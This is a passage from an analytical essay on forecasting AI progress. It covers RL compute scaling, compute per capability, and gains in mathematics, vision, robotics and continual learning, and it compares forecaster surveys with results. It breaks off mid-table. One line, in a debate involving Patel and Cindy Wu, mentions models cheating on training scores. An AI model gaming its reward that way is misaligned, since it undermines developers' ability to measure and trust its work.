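Ord reached a similar conclusion by looking at how much compute RL uses. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about 9%. When the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought leading developers were close to that point and expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before scaling RL further would require much more total compute.

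Slower growth in RL compute would reduce yearly gains even if RL kept working just as well. Many published results are roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. A year of thousandfold growth in RL compute would therefore bring three such gains, while a year of fourfold growth would bring only about 0.6, a fall of four fifths.

### Did progress slow in 2026?

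The first half of Epoch AI's forecast, that RL compute would catch up with pretraining compute, looks about right. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the two were equal, though Epoch AI thinks the true share of RL could have been lower. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. The largest developers do not publish their split, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when RL caught up.

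Progress on the ECI has not slowed. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points, and Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. The record therefore rose at about 14.5 points a year, close to the 15.5 measured after the break. At the pre-break rate of 8.3, it would have reached only about 161. But two scores are a weak test, since the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score alone allows any rate from about 9 to 17 points a year.

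Pretraining loss, another measure that companies have begun to publish, cannot settle whether gains from RL will last. It measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the RL stage. Someone who tracked only this number would miss both the gains from RL and any slowdown in them.

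Progress may have stayed fast for several reasons. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed earlier problems with pretraining, so its 2026 models may have improved through both pretraining and RL. RL methods have probably become more efficient, and developers increasingly credit AI with speeding up their research.

RL may also have more room to grow than the simple calculation suggests, because the training budget is not really fixed. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a small share of R&D compute at all three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the prices in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, 10²⁶ operations cost about $200 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's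 current annual compute spending.

A developer in that position can still expand RL quickly by taking compute from experiments or from serving customers. This would be a second catch-up, with the same limit as the first. If a developer raised the share of R&D compute used for final runs from a tenth to half, those runs could grow fivefold once. The shift would also leave less compute for experiments, which might slow the discovery of better algorithms.

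### How little an RL run learns from each attempt

Ord argues more broadly that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. That token carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a grade, which carries at most one bit.

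Even one bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries this much information on average:

−*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

When a model is graded only on whether it completes a task, the result of each attempt carries an average of 1 bit of information if the model's chance of success is 50%, but only 0.08 bits if it is 1%. The model therefore learns little from tasks that are far too hard for it, and equally little from tasks it almost always completes.

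At 3 bits per token in pretraining and 1 bit per 10,000 tokens in RL, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt may need a million tokens, which would raise the ratio to about three million.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more information than pass or fail. Information also differs in value, since learning whether a proof works is worth more than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. By this argument, RL's inefficiency makes returns diminish only if the information per token keeps falling, as it does when tasks get longer. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, developers would start further behind, but each tenfold increase in compute would help as much as the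 last.

Ord suspects that the gains from RL will be narrower than those from pretraining. Pretraining text covers so many subjects that a larger model improves at thousands of things its developers never had in mind. RL can greatly improve the skills a model practises, but it helps less with others. The flat trend on WeirdML V2 is consistent with this, though it is only one test.

### Is RL more expensive than it looks?

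Ord also estimated how much RL compute it takes to improve a score, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. Raising inference compute 100-fold lifted the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while raising RL compute 100-fold lifted it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL trend is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would require a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Earlier research suggests that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Developers could afford the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing, but they cannot afford another.

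Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for these figures is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also make the line steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used far less compute than OpenAI's, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling RL's slope would shrink the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold, and the millionfold increase to a thousandfold.

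The reply also disputes how long the extra inference cost lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has been falling about five- to tenfold a year, a rate that would cancel a 30-fold rise in the cost of an answer in one and a half to two years. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

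That helps people using an existing ability more than developers trying to reach the next one. Each new record may need more tokens than the last, so someone has to keep paying more to set one. A forecaster therefore has to know whether a question is about what the best model can do at any cost or about what people can afford to use.

### What the scaling curves show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how RL responds to more compute. They described a run with an S-curve:

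*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling on *R*, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an RL run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000. So RL can be almost as predictable as pretraining, at least on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

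But the formula also shows how quickly the gains from a single run can level off. In one set of the paper's experiments, *B* was about 2. At that value, the model makes half of its possible gain by *C*ₘ, 90% by three times that compute, and 99% by ten times, so further RL on the same model and the same problems adds almost nothing.

Further gains have to come from a higher ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and letting the model reason for longer also raised it. A larger model did much better still, surpassing the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

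Research from 2026 has not settled how soon gains from reinforcement learning reach a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) extended two training runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit its forecasting curves. The run on maths alone kept improving at a log-linear rate, but the run on maths and code levelled off and fell further and further below the log-linear forecast. Microsoft AI (2026) reports sustained log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps for MAI-Thinking-1, a model it built without copying another model's reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that a run's ceiling can be estimated reliably only after very long training.

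The same paper found that models did better after RL if they had predicted text better after pretraining. Together with the result on larger models, this suggests that RL can keep producing gains as long as developers keep improving the models they start from. It also means a slowdown in pretraining would eventually hold back RL.

### Harder tasks and longer answers

RL also needs a steady supply of new tasks, because old ones become too easy as a model improves. Khatri and colleagues stopped using any problem that their model already solved at least 90% of the time, and this raised the ceiling on the model's performance. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied problems.

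The industry has put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning (RL). Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which provides training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on RL. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has discussed extending RL to longer tasks and to work that is harder to check, in The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. These efforts show that developers expect RL to keep producing gains, but they don't show how much a model gains from a task with no clear right answer.

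A more recent development could let developers get more gains from the existing tasks. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from extra tokens only up to the most they had used on a task in training. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task would do no better with a million than with 100,000. Some newer models keep improving well beyond their training limit, at least in some fields. Tillman thinks that developers began to master this only within the past year, and that it works best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in maths and cybersecurity.

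This would weaken Ord's argument about long tasks, since developers could train on shorter attempts that yield more information per token. It would also move more of the compute from training to use, so a forecaster who tracks only training compute would miss part of the progress.

RL can therefore keep improving capabilities after its compute stops growing unusually fast, but probably more slowly unless better methods or more capable starting models make up the difference. Forecasters who expect an immediate return to the old pace will underpredict ECI scores by about 7 points for each year that the faster trend lasts. If progress does return to the old pace, those who extend the faster trend will overpredict scores by about 14 points after two years, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

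## Are the abilities AI still lacks harder to get per unit of computing power?

Progress could slow even if effective compute keeps growing at today's rate, because each further gain in ability might take more compute. In the simple model from the beginning, this would lower *k*, the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds to a score. Forecasters who extrapolated from past gains would then predict too much progress.

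Forecasts depend on whether the next step in ability takes more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last one did. The fact that AI still lacks some abilities doesn't show that the steps are getting harder, because some abilities would remain out of reach even if every step took the same number of orders of magnitude.

A test of whether the remaining abilities take more compute has to define the steps in ability in advance. Otherwise, anyone could call a step large or small to suit the result. The test also needs a measure of compute that doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform, so an ability that takes more compute can appear in their estimates as slower algorithmic progress. R&D compute avoids this problem because it counts only the operations a developer ran.

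### What month-long tasks would cost

METR's time horizon offers ready-made steps, since each doubling multiplies the length of a task by the same factor. Suppose that the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could reliably measure in May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the distance between them is:

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

The compute needed depends on how many times R&D compute must double for each doubling of the horizon. The last column assumes R&D compute triples every year.

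| Compute doublings per horizon doubling | Increase in R&D compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4× | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 10× | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 110× | 4.3 years |

Data collected by Whitfill and colleagues suggest that each doubling of time horizon at OpenAI has historically taken roughly one doubling of compute. Recent experience is closer to the lower figure of 0.6 compute doublings per horizon doubling. Horizons have lately doubled every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year, while a yearly tripling of compute is only 1.6 doublings.

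On software tasks, the ratio of compute to ability gained has fallen. Part of the fall probably came from developers rapidly expanding RL from a small base, which they can't repeat, so the ratio could go back up. If it rose to two, a forecaster who assumed the historical ratio would expect AI to manage month-long tasks about two years earlier than it would. Whitfill and colleagues treat their forecasts of how long a compute slowdown would delay AI as a lower bound if the ratio rises with scale, and as an upper bound if it falls.

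### Why later abilities might cost more

Long tasks give a model more chances to fail. If it has a constant chance *h* of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of *T* hours is e^(−*hT*), and its 50% horizon, the length of task it finishes half the time, is 0.69/*h*. Extending that horizon from 16 hours to a month of work therefore requires cutting the hourly chance of a fatal mistake from about 4.3% to about 0.4%.

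This standard is demanding, but it doesn't by itself mean that later doublings of the horizon need a larger proportional increase in compute. Each doubling requires the model to halve its mistake rate. If that rate falls as a power of compute, each halving multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. The factor rises only if some mistakes persist however much compute a developer adds. If such mistakes occurred in 0.2% of hours, the developer would have to cut the other mistakes about 19-fold instead of tenfold to reach a one-month horizon, and the horizon could never exceed about two months. However, a model that detects and corrects its mistakes can work for much longer than the formula implies.

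Another reason is that developers have already made the easiest gains. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in maths and coding, and much of the remaining work can't be checked this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed why many real-world tasks don't fit into RL training and how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics.

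Training data is also scarce for some abilities. The web contains billions of pages of finished writing, but little record of how a new employee learns a job, or of the forces in a person's fingers as they fold a shirt. More training compute does little to improve a skill that barely appears in the training data. Developers may have to collect the data physically, at a pace that doesn't depend on the price of chips.

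### Why a missing ability may be close

It is hard to tell from a low score how much more compute an ability needs. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil thinks extrapolation leads forecasters to expect a slightly better version of today's AI.

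Erdil gives several examples of this mistake. In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only what programmers could spell out as rules, and deep learning proved this wrong within a decade. Later, economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions, just before it began to generate text and images. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics and reading comprehension.

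Erdil sees the same weakness in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. His estimate leaves out anything new that AI might learn to do during those ten years.

Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. By the age of 30 a person has lived for about a billion seconds, so the brain has used about 10²⁴ operations to learn everything that person can do. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used about a thousand times as many. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, developers already have enough compute for any mental ability that people have, but they lack an algorithm that learns as efficiently.

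Erdil also estimates how long finding one might take. Evolution found such an algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025, which leaves 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. Erdil expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, covering three of them. If developers are equally likely to succeed at each one, their chance of finding the algorithm by then is 16% to 20%. Halving this to allow for errors in the model gives about 10%, which Erdil considered too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

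The calculation spreads uncertainty across the possibilities, so it can't show that the next ability will take little computing power. But Erdil also used the comparison with the brain to predict that AI would match people at science before it matched them at perception and physical skills. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, and very little time to perfect scientific reasoning. An influential study of jobs had instead treated scientific skill as protection against automation. The results of 2026 fit Erdil's order well.

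### Research mathematics

Mathematics is the best test so far, because many people thought research-level work needed something AI lacked. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, told Patel that AI was making papers richer and broader but not deeper, and that he expected people working with AI to dominate the field for a lot longer. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

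Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, originally had 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% and most leading models solved none of the problems, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% in June 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

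The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, which raised all models' scores. But even if the errors had made models score zero on those problems, and the problems were no harder than the rest, the early score would have been about 11% instead of 6.3% without the errors, and almost all of the rise would remain.

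Scores have climbed faster on research problems than they did on competition problems, the opposite of what we would expect if research problems were harder per unit of compute. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the record took almost two years to rise from 6.9% to 69.6%. On Tier 4, which has research problems, it took 11 months to rise from 6.3% to 88%. OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling each year, and at that pace it would have grown only about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) in the 14 months to September 2026. Better methods, including RL on checkable problems, must have produced much of the gain on Tier 4.

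A benchmark score can rise quickly just because its problems are similarly difficult, so a model that can solve one can soon solve most of the others. Open problems are better evidence, since nobody chose them to suit AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how quickly AI improved at math. In 2025, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026, it was solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. By that autumn, OpenAI's AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, in 88 hours. It also produced hundreds of other important results, some of which leading mathematicians had sought for decades.

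Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof. Patel quotes his view that there is very little evidence AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry", and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Ord may well be right about theory-building, but Patel's reply shows that forecasters can correctly identify an ability AI lacks and still be wrong about which tasks require it.

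Gains have also been uneven between neighbouring fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model a score of 170 on a maths version of the ECI and 164 on a software engineering version. If points on the two scales are comparable, the gap equals about five months of recent progress.

### Vision and consistency

AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, yet several leading models failed when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture were not steaming. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026.

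By November the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. A fall like this is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. But it matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work alone. Weaker models did much worse, and across all 18 the gap between sometimes and always getting a set of related questions right ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

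Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. This is direct evidence that a unit of inference compute improves performance less in vision. Kelly and colleagues didn't test how much additional training would help.

Other evidence on vision is mixed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions on tasks that people do easily, such as reading text, counting, and following moving objects, and finds consistent weaknesses in AI models. *FlowBench* (2026) tests how well people and models judge positions and distances in a scene after something moves. On questions such as how many objects are near a given object, GPT-6 Astra outscored people, 85.6% to 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

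Everyday reasoning in text used to look like a similar weakness. SimpleBench tests it with more than 200 questions, many of them trick questions. People without special knowledge once answered them better than any model. Nine people averaged 83.7%. After Claude Fable reached 81.9%, the benchmark's team crossed out its claim that people still do better.

### Robot control

AI still looks weakest at robotics, which is also where it has recently improved fastest. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models write code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. They practise each task five times, keep their notes, and then try it in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

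The results varied widely between tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

On real robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground, which evaluates robot models, also tracks the odds that the best system outscores π0, the leading robot model of October 2024. These odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On precision tasks, the odds did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold in three months.

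QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a similar jump on a real two-armed robot, where average success on 16 tasks rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts to spread out a T-shirt, but the new model managed it. Someone who had seen only those failures could have concluded that the success rate was probably below about 2%, but couldn't have known how close models were to succeeding.

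At a fourfold yearly rate, OpenAI's computing power would have grown by only about a quarter in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding skill would predict, so Playground suspects that developers began to train their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the long delay in robotics came from neglect by the leading developers. But specialised robotics companies had worked on the same tasks for years and progressed much more slowly, so neglect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

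The sudden gains may also be another one-off catch-up, like the early growth of RL. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks. At the average pace of the last two years, it would complete only about a quarter.

### Learning on the job

People improve at a job by doing it. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it can carry notes from one day to the next but doesn't build up skill the way a person does. Patel argued for a year and a half that this lack of "continual learning" was holding AI back at work, and hasn't abandoned the argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as a video editor.

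In November 2026 Patel nevertheless changed his forecast. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because developers can measure whether a new method works without needing a theory of why it does. On this view, AI can become a great AI researcher without learning on the job, and could then help invent the kind of learning it lacks.

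Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel suggested some measures of general ability in response, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity. These would test learning directly, but they would be less informative about jobs such as video editing, where the standard is whether a particular client likes the result.

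ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning by putting a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how hard such abilities are to measure. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. But EconoTimes (2026) explains that the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and needed a different adapter to reach the higher figure. A forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could therefore have been 37 points off even if the forecaster had judged the model correctly.

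Erdil expects a longer wait than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's main reason is that he doubts AI researchers could make enormous progress with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI automates research. So they disagree less about what AI lacks than about whether better software alone can supply it. If Erdil is right, the missing abilities will arrive only as fast as developers can add computing power and collect real-world data.

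### Where the evidence runs out

Nobody has a reliable series of measurements for software tasks longer than about 16 hours, so the computing power needed for further doublings of task length is unknown. The small amount needed per doubling in the last few years is a reasonable starting point, but further doublings may need more if longer tasks contain more work that no program can check.

Learning over weeks or months is even harder to assess, because short tests can't show whether a model would keep improving in a job. Short tests are even worse at measuring judgement that has no clear score, such as choosing a fruitful research question or knowing when a piece of writing is finished. Experts disagree about the right answer, and it may only become clear with time.

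The question should be easiest to settle for physical skills. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. If robots are still slow and clumsy at the end of 2027 despite much larger training budgets, the case that physical skills take more computing power to acquire than other skills will be far stronger.

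## Can well-known trends still surprise forecasters who extrapolate them?

Forecasts could stop being too low without any slowdown in AI progress if forecasters now expect the actual pace. By late 2024, scaling laws were well known and benchmark histories were public, so forecasters had plenty of trends to extrapolate. METR added its time horizons in March 2025. Forecasts made since then show how much these trends helped.

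### A survey of people who follow AI closely

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed its readers on how AI would progress in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

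Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real Python code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
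| OSWorld (simple tasks on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average signed error was between six and seven points, most of it from Cybench. Respondents also judged their uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges, which should contain the result 80% of the time, did so between 70% and 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

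The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but it was less impressive than it looks because two opposite errors happened to offset each other. Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, twelve times the old record and already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the earlier respondents' median was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median of those who answered after the announcement was about 10 points above it.

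### Starting from an old number

Part of the error on Cybench and revenue came from the starting figures in the survey. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast implied that the odds of solving a task would triple. The same increase from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, which would have cut the 20-point miss by almost half.

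The starting revenue figure was also out of date, because it was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have brought the December figure to about $22 billion, but actual growth was about 4.8-fold. On a log scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

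An old baseline can even make an overprediction look like an underprediction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of US working hours generative AI would assist, and told them that the latest figure was 2%. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most panellists expected 4% by the end of 2025, which was below the actual result of 5.7%. But they had expected the share to double, and it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint.

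### What a panel of experts expected

The institute has surveyed that panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as a mix of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute chose the experts for their standing, whereas AI Digest's respondents were self-selected.

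The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. The record reached 94% in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Some of the rise came from Epoch AI correcting faulty problems in June 2026, so the panel was forecasting scores on a somewhat harder version of the test.

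Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. More than six months before him, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Answering too early therefore can't explain the panel's lower forecasts.

The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. That figure may come from a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change.

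That result needs some caution, because a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no model had solved before. Each problem was worth 6.7 points, so a forecast of 14% meant about two right answers. The experts were still wrong by five years on the date, but the jump in score overstated the gain in ability.

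METR's measure gives a cleaner test of whether forecasters follow trends. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

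These forecasters had followed a trend, but apparently the slower one. If horizons double every 196.5 days, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.7 hours by the end of December. If they double every 131 days, the pace since 2023, it becomes 5.8 hours. METR estimated both rates for 50% horizons, so these calculations assume that 80% horizons grow equally fast. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

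The panel's longer-range answers followed neither trend. The median superforecaster expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even the slower trend reaches that horizon in August 2027. The experts' two medians imply that horizons would more than double in the rest of 2026 and then take well over two years to double again. Median answers to separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and compute growth may slow in 2028. But the answers resemble the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of training costs, in which they assumed an immediate slowdown.

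### Choosing between an old trend and a new one

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had assumed too little algorithmic progress in her biological anchors report. She came third in the AI Digest survey, which puts her among the best at this kind of forecast, but her next one still proved wrong within weeks.

In January 2026 the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised her median to 24 because horizons might recently have been growing faster, though this wasn't clear. At METR's two doubling times, five hours would grow in a year to about 18 or 35 hours, and 24 is close to their midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

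In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could be measured.

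Todd blames the same compromise for many of his early misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often landed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Averaging two possible trends is a sensible hedge, but the forecast will miss if either trend continues. The record on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before the trend break and 15.5 points a year after it. A forecaster who thinks the two rates are equally likely to continue will predict 11.9 points a year. After two years, that forecast will be about 7 points too low if the fast trend holds, or too high by the same amount if the slow one returns. Because the same change of pace affects many benchmarks, the forecaster will miss on all of them in the same direction, which will look like bias.

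A forecast should reflect this uncertainty with a range wide enough to include both trends, and its midpoint should move as evidence comes in. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project already expected faster progress than most. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

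### Why adding percentage points goes wrong

Todd's other mistake was to extrapolate benchmark scores as percentages. The odds of a right answer are usually a better guide. If a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, then:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, and a score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. In the formula for Epoch AI's maths index, the logarithm of the odds of answering any one question correctly rises linearly with the model's ability. So if ability rises steadily, the odds multiply by the same factor each month, while the percentage rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near 100%.

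Suppose that a model scores 2% and a later one scores 4%. One forecaster concludes that each step adds two points, and another that each step doubles the odds:

| Steps | Adding two points | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
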